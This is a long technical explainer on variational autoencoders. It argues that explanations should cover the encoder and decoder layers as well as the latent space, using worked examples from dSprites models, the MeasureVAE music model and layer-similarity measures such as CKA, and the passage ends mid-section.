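# Explaining the encoder and decoder layers of variational autoencoders, not only the latent space

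## How a variational autoencoder works

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a pair of neural networks that learn together to compress data and rebuild it. The encoder maps an input, such as an image or a few bars of music, to a probability distribution over a short list of numbers. This list is the bottleneck, or latent space. The decoder turns numbers drawn from that distribution into a reconstruction of the input. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the design, and researchers have since used it to generate new data and to look for the main ways a data set varies.

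Most explanations of trained VAEs focus on the bottleneck because it is small and changing one of its numbers often visibly changes the output. But most of the computation happens in the encoder and decoder layers on either side, as we can see by following one input through the whole network.

### One image, from input to reconstruction

The networks in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2025) are small and of a common type, and their sizes make a convenient example. The input is a 64×64 picture from dSprites, a synthetic collection of 737,280 images that each show one white shape on a black background. The images vary in five properties: shape, scale, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position.

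A layer is one stage of the computation that takes in a set of numbers and outputs another. Each position in the output is a unit, and the unit's value for a given input is its activation. The encoder's first layer slides 32 filters, each 4×4 pixels, across the image two pixels at a time. Each filter produces a 32×32 map of activations, with negative values set to zero. Each of the next two layers applies filters to the previous layer's maps, halving their width and height and doubling the number of maps. The decoder goes through the same sizes in reverse.

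| Stage | Output | Number of values |
|---|---|---|
| Input | one 64×64 image | 4,096 |
| Encoder layer 1 | 32 maps of 32×32 | 32,768 |
| Encoder layer 2 | 64 maps of 16×16 | 16,384 |
| Encoder layer 3 | 128 maps of 8×8 | 8,192 |
| Bottleneck | 10 means and 10 log-variances, then 10 sampled values | 20, then 10 |
| Decoder layer 1 | 128 maps of 8×8 | 8,192 |
| Decoder layer 2 | 64 maps of 16×16 | 16,384 |
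| Decoder layer 3 | 32 maps of 32×32 | 32,768 |
| Output | one 64×64 image | 4,096 |

An inner layer is any layer of the encoder or decoder other than the input, the bottleneck and the output. This network has six inner layers, with 114,688 activations in total, compared with ten latent values. The encoder's first inner layer has eight times as many values as the input image, so the encoder expands the image before compressing it.

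In this report, a concept is a property of the data that people can name and label, such as the scale of a sprite or the density of notes in a melody. The architecture does not assign concepts to particular units.

At the end of the encoder, a linear step turns the 8,192 activations of the third layer into a mean μ and a log-variance for each of the ten latent dimensions. The network outputs the log-variance because a linear step can produce any number, but a standard deviation must be positive. Taking the exponential of half the log-variance gives a positive standard deviation σ, as *VAE Explainer* (Bertucci and Endert, 2024) shows in its browser demonstration.

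Then comes the sampling step. For each dimension the model draws a noise value ε from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and computes

z = μ + σ × ε

If the encoder outputs a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the noise value is −0.4, the decoder receives z = 1.2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.0. Another pass with the same picture would give a different z, and therefore different activations throughout the decoder, unless the experimenter fixes the noise or uses the mean.

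Training depends on this formula because adjusting the encoder's weights means working backwards from errors in the output, which requires a derivative at every step. A value drawn directly at random has no usable derivative with respect to μ and σ. When the randomness enters separately through ε, the remaining steps are ordinary arithmetic on μ and σ, so the derivatives can be calculated. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) calls this the reparameterization trick.

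The decoder turns the ten values of z back into a picture. Its last step maps every output to a value between 0 and 1, so for a black-and-white image each output can serve as the probability that the corresponding pixel is white. To generate a new picture, one skips the encoder, draws ten values from the standard normal distribution and decodes them.

### What training rewards

For an input x, training adjusts both networks to make the following quantity as large as possible:

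L(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z|x) is the distribution that the encoder produces for x, called the (approximate) posterior. The prior p(z) is a fixed distribution, almost always the standard normal in every dimension. The decoder gives p(x|z), the probability of the original input given the latent values. E is the average over z drawn from the encoder's distribution.

The reconstruction term, E[log p(x|z)], is high when the decoder gives the original input a high probability. For black-and-white images, it is a sum over pixels. If the decoder gives a white pixel a 0.9 probability of being white, that pixel contributes log 0.9, or about −0.11. At a probability of 0.1, it contributes about −2.30, so confident mistakes lower the term a lot.

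The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from the prior. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise. For normal distributions it has an exact formula, derived in Kingma and Welling's 2013 paper, and each latent dimension contributes

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

The dimension in the example has μ = 1.2 and σ = 0.5. Then μ² is 1.44, σ² is 0.25 and log σ² is −1.386, so the divergence is ½ (1.44 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 1.04 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 has zero divergence, but its samples are then pure noise. The total penalty for an input is the sum of the divergences over the ten dimensions.

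Besides balancing two goals, L(x) serves as a substitute for log p(x), the log-probability of the data under the model. Ideally one would maximise log p(x) directly, but this requires an integral over every possible z, which is intractable for a neural network. L(x) can never exceed log p(x), so it is called the evidence lower bound. The gap between them is the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true distribution of z given x. Raising L(x) therefore tends to improve both the decoder as a model of the data and the encoder as an approximation of that true distribution.

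In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) treat each latent dimension as a noisy channel and show that the average KL is an upper limit on how much information about the input can pass through. The encoder can send more only by spreading the means of different inputs apart or by shrinking the standard deviations, and both raise the KL penalty. The researchers trained a simplified model that received the true dSprites properties instead of pictures, and slowly raised the permitted KL from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats the model transmitted only position. Reconstructions also reflected scale at 7.3 nats, shape at 15.4 and orientation at 23.8. The order makes sense because a sprite drawn slightly out of place gets many pixels wrong, while a slightly rotated one gets few wrong.

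Neither term of the objective directly constrains the activations of the inner layers. These activations can take any form that helps the encoder produce a good μ and σ or the decoder produce a good picture, and that form may not match concepts people use.

### Traversals, disentanglement and collapse

The standard way to inspect a bottleneck is the latent traversal. Burgess and colleagues describe encoding a starting image, moving one latent dimension from −3 to 3 while holding the others at their inferred values, and decoding at each step to produce a row of images. If only the size of the sprite changes along the row, that dimension seems to control size.

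One test used a very simple data set, a blurred spot that varied only in its horizontal and vertical position. A standard VAE spread these two properties over four latent dimensions. In places, a small step in the latent space made the spot jump or produced two spots. A model with a much heavier KL penalty used two dimensions, and the spot moved smoothly as either one changed.

This second model comes close to what researchers mean by disentanglement, the degree to which each latent dimension corresponds to one factor of variation in the data. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, use the one-dimension-one-factor definition but acknowledge that it is simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors. They also think traversals are a poor basis for comparing models. A fair comparison would need many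 starting images and several training runs, and someone would have to judge all the rows by eye.

Two numerical scores recur in the literature, and both require data with known factors:

- DCI (disentanglement, completeness, informativeness), from Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, fits models that predict each factor from the latent values, and its disentanglement part runs from 0, when every dimension helps equally with all factors, to 1, when each helps with only one.
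- MIG (mutual information gap), from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, finds the two latent dimensions that carry the most information about a factor, takes the difference between them on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages over factors.

The scores can diverge widely. On 3DShapes, a set of rendered coloured objects, Roy and colleagues measured a DCI disentanglement of 0.805 for a model with a raised KL penalty, but a MIG of only 0.169. Such a difference can arise when two dimensions both track object colour and nothing else, which makes DCI disentanglement high but the gap for colour small. A statement that a model "is disentangled" means little without the name of the score. Both scores also evaluate only the bottleneck, not how the encoder separated the factors.

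A latent dimension can avoid the KL penalty completely if its distribution equals the prior for every input, but it then carries no information, which is called posterior collapse. In practice the match is close rather than exact, as *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (2023) points out, so identifying collapsed dimensions requires a cut-off. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) counts a dimension as informative only if its KL, averaged over the data, exceeds a small threshold. Averaging matters because a dimension with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.98 for one input has a KL of about 0.005 nats for that input, but might have a large mean, and therefore a large KL, for others.

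Collapse of a few dimensions can be harmless. With five factors and ten dimensions, some dimensions are likely to be idle, and their traversals should show nearly identical pictures. Idle dimensions can still disrupt measurements. Roy and colleagues got infinite DCI values in several runs because of them and had to use other scores. Collapse of the whole bottleneck is more serious. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) links it to flexible decoders, such as the recurrent networks that generate text one word at a time. Such a decoder can produce plausible output without using z, in which case a study of the latent space would find nothing.

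### Variants of the basic model

Five variants come up repeatedly in work on explaining VAEs. All of them alter the bottleneck or the penalty on it.

- β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1, which tends to improve disentanglement and worsen reconstruction.
- FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih proposed, keeps the ordinary KL term and adds a penalty on total correlation, a measure of statistical dependence among the latent dimensions, which it estimates with an extra classifier network.
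- β-TC-VAE, from Chen and colleagues, splits the KL term into three parts (information about the input, total correlation, and each dimension's distance from the prior) and puts extra weight on total correlation without needing another network.
- DIP-VAE, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, penalises covariance between latent dimensions, with version I applying the penalty to the encoder's means and version II to the sampled values.
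- VQ-VAE, from *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017), replaces the normal distributions with a codebook, a learned table of vectors, and passes the decoder whichever entry lies nearest to the encoder's output.

Roy and colleagues gave all three parts of the β-TC-VAE penalty a weight of 1, so the parts add up to the ordinary KL term and their β-TC-VAE is essentially a second standard VAE. The two models' scores are almost the same. On dSprites, for example, the β-TC-VAE has a DCI of 0.090 and the standard VAE has 0.100.

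The first four variants encourage separate dimensions without specifying what each should represent, whereas latent space regularisation ties a chosen dimension to a chosen attribute.

### Three questions about a layer

Explaining a layer can mean identifying what it represents, which parts of the input it used, or what would change if someone altered it. Evidence that answers one of these questions may not answer the others.

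If one can work out a sprite's orientation from the activations of the second encoder layer, that layer represents orientation, meaning that its activations vary with orientation across a set of inputs. The model may still not use this information. Kim and Mnih show a β-VAE whose bottleneck used three dimensions to capture position and scale but left out orientation. Its early layers very probably still responded differently to an upright square and a tilted one, since the pixels differ, but that difference never reached the decoder.

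The question about evidence is which parts of a given input the encoder uses. Two encoders might both represent scale, one by adding up the white pixels and the other by measuring the distance between opposite edges. They would agree on solid shapes but not on a hollow ring. The problem is harder with real data because concepts occur together. For example, the labelled attributes in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity face photographs, are correlated, so activations that track one attribute may depend on pixels that belong to another.

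To learn how activations affect the output, one has to intervene by setting some of them to new values, running the rest of the network and comparing the outputs. Roy and colleagues say their work differs in this way from an earlier layer-by-layer study of VAEs, which recorded responses to inputs without altering anything inside the model. A latent traversal is also an intervention, but it changes only the bottleneck activations, so it treats the decoder as a single block and bypasses the encoder. One weakness of intervening is that the new values may form a combination that no real input would produce, and the response may then be poor evidence of how the network normally works.

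## What an explanation of the bottleneck leaves out

MeasureVAE, a model that encodes and rebuilds single measures (bars) of melody, shows how much an explanation of the bottleneck can cover. Pati, Lerch and Hadjeres designed it as part of a system for filling gaps in scores, described in *Learning to Traverse Latent Spaces for Musical Score Inpainting* (2019). Bryan-Kinns, Banar and colleagues then tied four of its latent dimensions to musical attributes in *Exploring XAI for the Arts* (2023). They first presented this work at a 2021 workshop on explainable AI (XAI).

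### Four labelled dimensions out of 256

Bryan-Kinns and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 Irish folk melodies, all single lines without chords. Each 4/4 measure is a row of 24 symbols, six per beat. A symbol is the name of a note that starts at that point, a continuation mark that prolongs whatever came before, or a rest. The encoder compresses the row into 256 latent values.

Ordinary training gives no hint of what any of these values does. Latent space regularisation fixes the meaning of some of them through an extra penalty. Hadjeres, Nielsen and Pachet (2017), in *GLSR-VAE*, had already used an early form of it to vary melodies continuously. The version in MeasureVAE comes from Pati and Lerch, and it compares every pair of measures in a training batch. For measures i and j, with latent values z and attribute values a, the penalty is the average over all pairs of

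(tanh(zᵢ − zⱼ) − sgn(aᵢ − aⱼ))²

The sgn function returns 1, 0 or −1 depending on which measure has more of the attribute, and tanh maps the latent difference into the range from −1 to 1. If the first measure has eight notes and the second has five, and their values on the density dimension are 0.9 and 0.4, then tanh(0.5) is about 0.46 and the penalty is (0.46 − 1)², or about 0.29. Swapping the two latent values raises it to about 2.14. The penalty is therefore lower when the values are in the right order and further apart, but it doesn't require even spacing. Moving up the density dimension should add notes, though one step may add one note and the next may add three.

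To check the result, the researchers scored how well one can predict each attribute from its dimension alone.

| Dimension | Attribute | Definition | Score with the penalty | Score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Rhythmic complexity | How syncopated the measure is | 0.80 | 0.00015 |
| 1 | Note range | Highest pitch minus lowest pitch | 0.99 | 0.0000091 |
| 2 | Note density | Number of notes in the measure | 0.99 | 0.000017 |
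| 3 | Average interval jump | Mean pitch distance between neighbouring notes | 0.91 | 0.0000012 |

The labels barely reduced accuracy. The regularised model rebuilt 99.68% of symbols in the validation data, compared with 99.77% for the ordinary one. Because the ordinary model rebuilds nearly every symbol, its latent vector must encode the number of notes somewhere. Its near-zero scores therefore mean only that none of the first four dimensions encodes that number on its own. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison for their demonstration, in which users of the ordinary model would control the four directions along which its latent vectors vary most.

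They list as a limitation that "we only focus on explainability of the latent space", and they propose concept whitening, which aligns a layer's axes with named concepts, for the encoder and decoder. The unexplained part is large. Pati and colleagues describe an encoder with two recurrent layers, each of which processes the symbols of a measure in sequence, forwards and backwards, with 512 units per direction. The two layers together produce 2,048 activations per symbol and 49,152 per measure before the encoder produces any latent values.

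### How well the labels hold up

A label on a latent dimension is useful only if changing that dimension changes the labelled attribute and little else. *Exploring Variational Auto-Encoder Architectures, Configurations, and Datasets for Generative Music Explainable AI* (Bryan-Kinns, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests this by comparing MeasureVAE with AdversarialVAE. AdversarialVAE feeds the attribute values directly to the decoder, and an extra classifier pushes the encoder to remove them from the latent vector. With 256 latent dimensions, MeasureVAE reconstructed 99.5% of test symbols and AdversarialVAE 95.0%.

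MeasureVAE had more side effects than AdversarialVAE, however. When the researchers raised note density, rhythmic complexity tended to rise too, with a rank correlation of 0.34, compared with 0.18 for AdversarialVAE. Raising note range also increased the average interval jump (0.29 against 0.15). The source of these side effects is unclear because the researchers raised an attribute by moving each latent vector along the difference between the average vectors of two groups of melodies. This can shift all 256 dimensions, so the extra complexity may come from the direction of the move rather than from how the decoder uses the density dimension.

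They also trained MeasureVAE on Irish folk, Turkish makam, Bach and popular music, with latent spaces of 4 to 256 dimensions and two or four regularised attributes. With four attributes, the prediction score exceeded 0.95 in 69 of 112 cases. They recommend 32 or 64 dimensions for general use because reconstruction stops improving at about 32 and the ranking of the scores settles at 64. The quality of a label varied with the music. For Irish melodies with two regularised attributes, for example, the score for rhythmic complexity never exceeded 0.832.

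Pettenò, Mezza and Bernardini (2025), in *On the Joint Minimization of Regularization Loss Functions*, found a conflict within the training objective. They trained 18 models on four-bar melodies, one for each combination of three forms of the attribute penalty, three attributes and two penalty weights. With the low weight, the rank correlation between the latent dimension and the attribute of the output was only 0.40 to 0.66. With the high weight it exceeded 0.99, but under two of the three penalties the dimension's distribution deviated from its standard normal prior. For melodic contour (the average pitch change between notes), the overlap between that distribution and the prior was 0.60 under the pairwise penalty, where 1 means identical.

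This matters to anyone who generates music by drawing latent values from the prior, because many draws will fall where the encoder rarely places real melodies. The third penalty largely solved the problem. It first applies a power transform to make the attribute values roughly normally distributed, and for contour it reached an overlap of 0.92 with the correlation still above 0.99. Better labels are therefore possible, but all these measurements concern latent values and finished melodies.

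### The same latent value from different computations

An encoder can compute note density in at least two ways. It can add up the symbols that start a note, or it can add up the continuations and rests and subtract them from 24. For a measure with 8 note starts, 14 continuations and 2 rests, the first method gives 8 and the second gives 24 − 14 − 2 = 8. The two methods agree on every valid measure because every measure has exactly 24 symbols, so encoders that used them would get identical scores in the table above.

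If a faulty file conversion blanks out three note starts, the first encoder gives a density of 5, while the second still gives 8. If it blanks out three continuations instead, the first gives 8 and the second gives 11. The latent value would look wrong in some of these cases, but it would not show which method produced the error. Nobody has established which method MeasureVAE uses, and it could well use a mixture of both.

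The decoder does the opposite and turns one number into a rhythm. In Pati and colleagues' design, the latent vector sets the starting state of a beat network, which runs for four steps, one per beat. The output of each step passes through a linear layer and sets the starting state of a tick network, which produces the six symbols of that beat. Eight notes might fall two to a beat, or five on the first beat and one on each of the others. The beat network might fix how many notes each beat gets and leave only their placement to the tick network. Or it might pass on a general signal that the measure is busy, and the tick network would then determine the number of notes. In either case, a latent traversal shows only the finished rhythm.

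The counting methods at least give different results on damaged input, but some differences between inner layers never change the latent value, whatever the input. A small linear encoder can show this. Its hidden layer has two units, one for the number of notes in the first half of the measure and one for the number in the second half. The next layer adds them to get density. For a measure with five notes in the first half and three in the second, the hidden activations are (5, 3) and the latent value is 8.

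Now rotate the hidden layer by 45 degrees. The new activations are

((5 − 3)/√2, (5 + 3)/√2) = (1.41, 5.66)

and the next layer undoes the rotation by ignoring the first unit and multiplying the second by √2, which gives 8 again. This works for every input. In matrix terms, the first layer's weights W₁ become RW₁ and the second layer's weights W₂ become W₂Rᵀ, where R is the rotation. Their product stays W₂W₁ because RᵀR is the identity. The bottleneck and the output are unchanged, but the hidden units now have different meanings. In the first network, no hidden unit holds density, while in the second, one unit holds density and the other holds the imbalance between the two halves.

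Real networks have less freedom than this because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit. If a layer sets negative activations to zero, as in the dSprites network from the previous section, the next layer cannot generally undo an arbitrary rotation. It can still exactly undo reordering the units or scaling them by positive factors. The nonlinearity therefore gives individual units some special status, but it does not make them correspond to concepts such as density.

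### Why latent axes line up with factors

Trained VAEs often separate factors such as scale and position onto different latent axes to some degree, even though the idealised objective does not favour this. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2019) proves that one can rotate the latent space, let the decoder undo the rotation, and leave both the log-likelihood and the evidence lower bound unchanged, because the standard normal prior is the same in every direction.

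Their explanation is that the usual encoder outputs one standard deviation per latent dimension and no correlations between dimensions, so the covariance matrix of its noise is diagonal. The cloud of noise around each mean can stretch along the axes but cannot tilt. Rotating the latent space therefore changes how much the noise disturbs the reconstruction.

A linear decoder that turns two latent values, x and y, into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y, illustrates this. Noise in x with variance σx² adds (16 + 9 + 25)σx², or 50σx², to the expected squared error, while noise in y adds only 3σy². The KL term penalizes small standard deviations, so assume that training must keep the product σxσy equal to 0.01. The added error is smallest when x has much less noise than y, and it is then 2 × √(50 × 3) × 0.01, or about 0.245.

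If we rotate the latent space by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the decoder produces the same outputs from the means. But the factors of 50 and 3 become 30.5 and 22.5, and the lowest possible error rises to about 0.524. Both dimensions now affect the output strongly, so neither can absorb much noise without adding much error, and training would favour the original arrangement.

In general, the noise does least damage when the output changes caused by different latent dimensions are at right angles to each other. These changes are the columns of the decoder's Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each latent value. Rolínek and colleagues prove that the columns are orthogonal at every optimum of a simplified training problem. The proof assumes that every latent dimension either has very little noise or is ignored by the decoder. This assumption seems reasonable,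 since the simplified KL term in their experiments stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training.

They also removed the suspected cause by training a β-VAE that outputs a full covariance matrix, so the noise no longer had to align with the latent axes. On dSprites, its disentanglement score (a variant of MIG) was 0.12, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder. Its decoder's distance from orthogonality was 1.73, close to the 1.86 of a random decoder and well above the ordinary β-VAE's 0.76.

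Later experiments support this account. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) replaced the diagonal distribution with a more flexible one and kept the rest of the β-VAE the same. Average DCI disentanglement over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, although the ordinary model's results on 3DShapes varied a lot between runs. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) found that on dSprites, disentanglement broadly increased with β in models with a diagonal covariance, but not in models with a full one.

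None of this makes individual units in the inner layers correspond to separate factors. The orthogonality result concerns the Jacobian of the whole decoder, which is the product of the Jacobians of its layers. If one layer applies a rotation and the next undoes it, the rotation cancels out of that product. The KL term also penalizes precision only at the bottleneck, so there is no equivalent trade-off in the inner layers. A model can have one latent dimension for scale and another for position, and still mix the two across all the units of the first decoder layer.

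### When the bottleneck is enough

One could object that the inner layers do not matter, because everything that reaches the decoder passes through the bottleneck. If two melodies have the same latent vector, the decoder treats them identically, whatever happened in the encoder. Someone who knows what each latent vector produces can then predict the output without examining the inner layers. AdversarialVAE is an exception, because its decoder receives the attributes separately, but in MeasureVAE and most of the models in the previous section, everything does pass through the bottleneck.

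For steering a model, the objection is largely right. In the MeasureVAE demonstration, a musician moves a dot on two pads, one for rhythmic complexity and note range and the other for note density and interval jump. Bryan-Kinns and colleagues took ten values along each of these four dimensions, kept the other 252 as the encoder had set them, and decoded all 10,000 combinations in advance, so the decoder does not run while the musician plays. Knowing how its layers work would not help anyone predict what a given position of the dot will sound like.

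However, such a catalogue covers only one input melody and four dimensions. Testing ten values along each of the 256 dimensions would require 10²⁵⁶ combinations, so one has to extrapolate the output for most latent vectors from a few samples. The decoder's smoothness helps, but *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (2026) cautions that the outputs between known points need not resemble anything in the data.

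A latent vector determines what the decoder will do, but it is not enough to diagnose an error, because many different computations could have produced it. Suppose that a measure with eight notes gets a density value typical of twelve. The bottleneck shows that something went wrong in the encoder, which is useful, but not whether the encoder treated some continuations as new notes or gave too much weight to one beat. If the density value is right but the output has twelve notes, the fault is in the decoder, but it could have arisen in either the beat network or the tick network.

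Bank analysts who do not know what triggered an alert have no clear place to start their review, as Rossi (2025) points out in *Latent Space Interpretability for Autoencoders in Financial Crime Detection*. Rossi trained β-VAEs on a year of transaction data per account and measured how well individual latent dimensions matched aspects of account behaviour. Labelled dimensions would show analysts what kind of behaviour is unusual. But Rossi defines each aspect as a feature's average over the whole year, so a label cannot show which transactions moved the latent value.

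Relating the latent values back to the input only partly closes this gap. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* offers two tools, tested on seven tabular and image datasets. One runs latent traversals and records how much every output feature varies. The other fits a sparse regression that predicts the latent means from as few input features as it can. The paper presents the regression as a linear summary of associations, not as a substitute for the encoder. In the note-counting example, a sparse regression given the numbers of note starts, continuations and rests would probably pick the number of note starts, because one feature is simpler than two, even if the encoder actually subtracted the other symbols from 24.

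Unusual inputs are the other case where the bottleneck is not enough, because the labels come from tests on ordinary data. In Noel-Hirst and Bryan-Kinns (2023), *An Autoethnographic Exploration of XAI in Algorithmic Composition*, the first author, a composer, gave MeasureVAE melodies based on Euclidean rhythms. These rhythms spread notes as evenly as possible over a number of steps, such as three notes over seven steps, and are absent from the Irish training data. The model returned different melodies, with features that seemed to reflect the training data more than the composer's input. The composer still found the labelled dimensions helpful and used their values to make later melodies less dense or complex.

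This is one musician's account, without measurements, so we can't determine from it how often such changes occur. The encoder may have given the unfamiliar rhythm nearly the same latent vector as a familiar Irish one, losing the difference before decoding began. Or the vector may have preserved the rhythm, and the decoder may have turned it into something closer to its training data. We can't determine which happened from the latent values, and the density value could be correct in either case.

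## Comparing representations across layers

To find where a network loses something, such as the composer's unfamiliar rhythms, one can run a fixed set of inputs through it, record every layer's activations, and chart how the arrangement of the inputs changes from layer to layer. This requires no labels. Inputs that lie close together in one layer may lie far apart in the next, and layers that separate or merge groups of inputs are worth explaining.

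### Two similarity scores

A layer's activations form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. Two layers rarely have the same number of columns, and the first unit of one layer need not correspond to the first unit of another. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoid this problem by comparing inputs instead of units. They measure how similar each pair of inputs' activations is in each layer, then check whether the two sets of similarities agree.

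Their score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. First subtract each unit's average from its column. For the resulting tables X and Y, the linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

For example, hidden layer X of the small note-counting encoder from the previous section has two units, one for the number of notes in each half of the measure. The next layer, Y, adds the two counts to get density.

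| Measure | X | X centred | Y | Y centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 3) | (2, 1) | 8 | 3 |
| B | (1, 3) | (−2, 1) | 4 | −1 |
| C | (3, 0) | (0, −2) | 3 | −2 |

XᵀX has 8 and 6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is √(64 + 36) = 10. YᵀY is 9 + 1 + 4 = 14. YᵀX is (8, 6), and its squared norm is 100. The CKA is therefore 100 / (10 × 14), or about 0.71. It is below 1 because the three measures are roughly equally far apart in the hidden layer, while in the density layer B and C are only one note apart and A is much farther from both.

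Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees, as in the previous section, leaves its CKA with Y at 0.71, and the CKA between the original and rotated hidden layers is exactly 1. Multiplying a whole layer by a constant also leaves CKA unchanged, but doubling only the first hidden unit lowers the CKA with Y to 0.64.

Kornblith and colleagues chose this behaviour deliberately. Some older scores ignore every invertible linear change, including the stretching of single units. The researchers prove that such a score cannot distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, provided that the inputs' activations are linearly independent. This would be a serious limitation in the studies below, because they use 5,000 inputs and the first encoder layer of the dSprites network has 32,768 units.

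Procrustes distance is an alternative that rotates or reflects one cloud of points to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains:

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖*

Here ‖·‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions. If both tables are first scaled to a norm of 1, the distance runs from 0 to 2, and subtracting half of it from 1 gives a similarity. For the example, this is 10/14, or 0.71 again. Doubling the first hidden unit raises the Procrustes similarity to 0.74 but lowers CKA, so the two scores can move in opposite directions.

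### Dimension and neighbours

*Understanding Variational Autoencoders with Intrinsic Dimension and Information Imbalance* (Camboulin, Doimo and Glielmo, 2024) applies two other measures to every layer of a VAE. Intrinsic dimension describes the shape of a layer's cloud of points, and information imbalance describes what the layer preserves.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates that the data locally need. Points along a bent wire have three spatial coordinates each but an intrinsic dimension of one, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate them. To estimate it, the researchers find the two nearest neighbours of each of N inputs and divide the distance to the second by the distance to the first. If μ is this ratio, the estimate is

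N / Σ log μ

An average log μ of 0.5 gives a dimension of 2, and an average of 0.05 gives 20. The estimate works because in a space with many dimensions, a point's second-nearest neighbour is usually only slightly further away than its nearest.

Information imbalance measures how well closeness in one layer predicts closeness in another. Each input's nearest neighbour in layer A has a rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest to that input. The imbalance from A to B is the average of these ranks multiplied by 2/N, where N is the number of inputs. With 5,000 inputs, an average rank of 250 gives an imbalance of 0.1. The imbalance is almost 0 if the nearest neighbours always match. If closeness in A doesn't help predict closeness in B, the average rank is about 2,500 and the imbalance is about 1.

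This measure has a direction, unlike CKA and Procrustes. If y = sin(x), x determines y, but many values of x give the same y, so the imbalance from x to y is lower than from y to x. In a network that discards information, this asymmetry can show which of two layers has kept more.

### Encoders settle before decoders

Bonheme and Grzes (2022) describe *How do Variational Autoencoders Learn?* as the first experimental study of representational similarity between VAEs. They trained 300 models, one for each combination of four training objectives, five penalty strengths, five random starting points and three datasets. The objectives were β-VAE, β-TC-VAE, DIP-VAE II and Annealed VAE, which raises the permitted KL during training. The datasets were dSprites, Cars3D (rendered cars) and smallNorb (photographs of toys).

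For each dataset, the researchers ran 5,000 images through the models at five points in training and recorded the input and 15 layers: six in the encoder, six in the decoder, and the means, log-variances and sampled values in between. They computed 470 million CKA scores and released more than 45 million. Procrustes takes much longer to compute, so they used it only on Cars3D, where it gave similar results.

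Bonheme and Grzes found that the encoder settled long before the decoder. On Cars3D, the encoder layers of a β-TC-VAE after 25 epochs (passes through the training data) were already very similar to those after 1,090 epochs, while the mean, log-variance and decoder layers changed much more in that time. The same pattern appeared on dSprites between epochs 2 and 26, and on smallNorb between epochs 10 and 410. They attribute this to the decoder getting all its information through the latent values, which means it cannot settle until the encoder has. They suggest that this also explains why decoders with direct access to the input tend to ignore the latent values, since these decoders can improve before the encoder settles.

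The training objective also had little effect on the encoder's inner layers. Raising β from 1 to 8 on dSprites left all six of these layers nearly unchanged but altered the latent and decoder layers. When models had different objectives but comparable penalties, the CKA between their encoder layers was close to 1. Their latent and decoder layers were also similar on Cars3D and smallNorb, but less so on dSprites. By altering inputs and tracing the effects, Roy and colleagues similarly found that the convolutional layers of a standard VAE and a β-VAE behave in essentially the same way, so the penalty seems to act mainly on the encoder's final linear layer.

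This fits the previous section's argument that bottleneck penalties do not organise the inner layers.

However, the encoder may seem to settle early partly because its layers preserve the structure of the input even before training. Bonheme and Grzes find that the encoder layers become similar to the input within a few epochs, and two layers that both preserve the arrangement of the inputs will be similar to each other whatever else they do. Using a different measure and dataset, Camboulin and colleagues found that the information imbalance from each layer to the input was zero up to the bottleneck before any training, so random weights were enough to preserve which images were neighbours. The comparisons above begin after 2, 10 or 25 epochs, so they cannot separate this initial structure from the effects of learning. A CKA score between the untrained and fully trained encoder would be a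 useful baseline.

### Means, samples and idle dimensions

A VAE's bottleneck has two versions, the latent means and the sampled values, and a layer comparison can give different results depending on which one it uses. *Be More Active!* (Bonheme and Grzes, 2021) investigated why the means are more correlated with each other than the samples are. The higher correlation had raised doubts about whether the means are as disentangled as scores for the samples suggest.

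One study analysed 9,000 models from the public library disentanglement_lib and classified their latent dimensions by the variance that the encoder outputs. A dimension is active if its variance stays within 0.1 of 0 for all inputs, which keeps its samples close to the mean. It is passive, or collapsed, if the variance stays within 0.1 of 1. The rest are mixed, and most of these are active for some inputs and passive for others.

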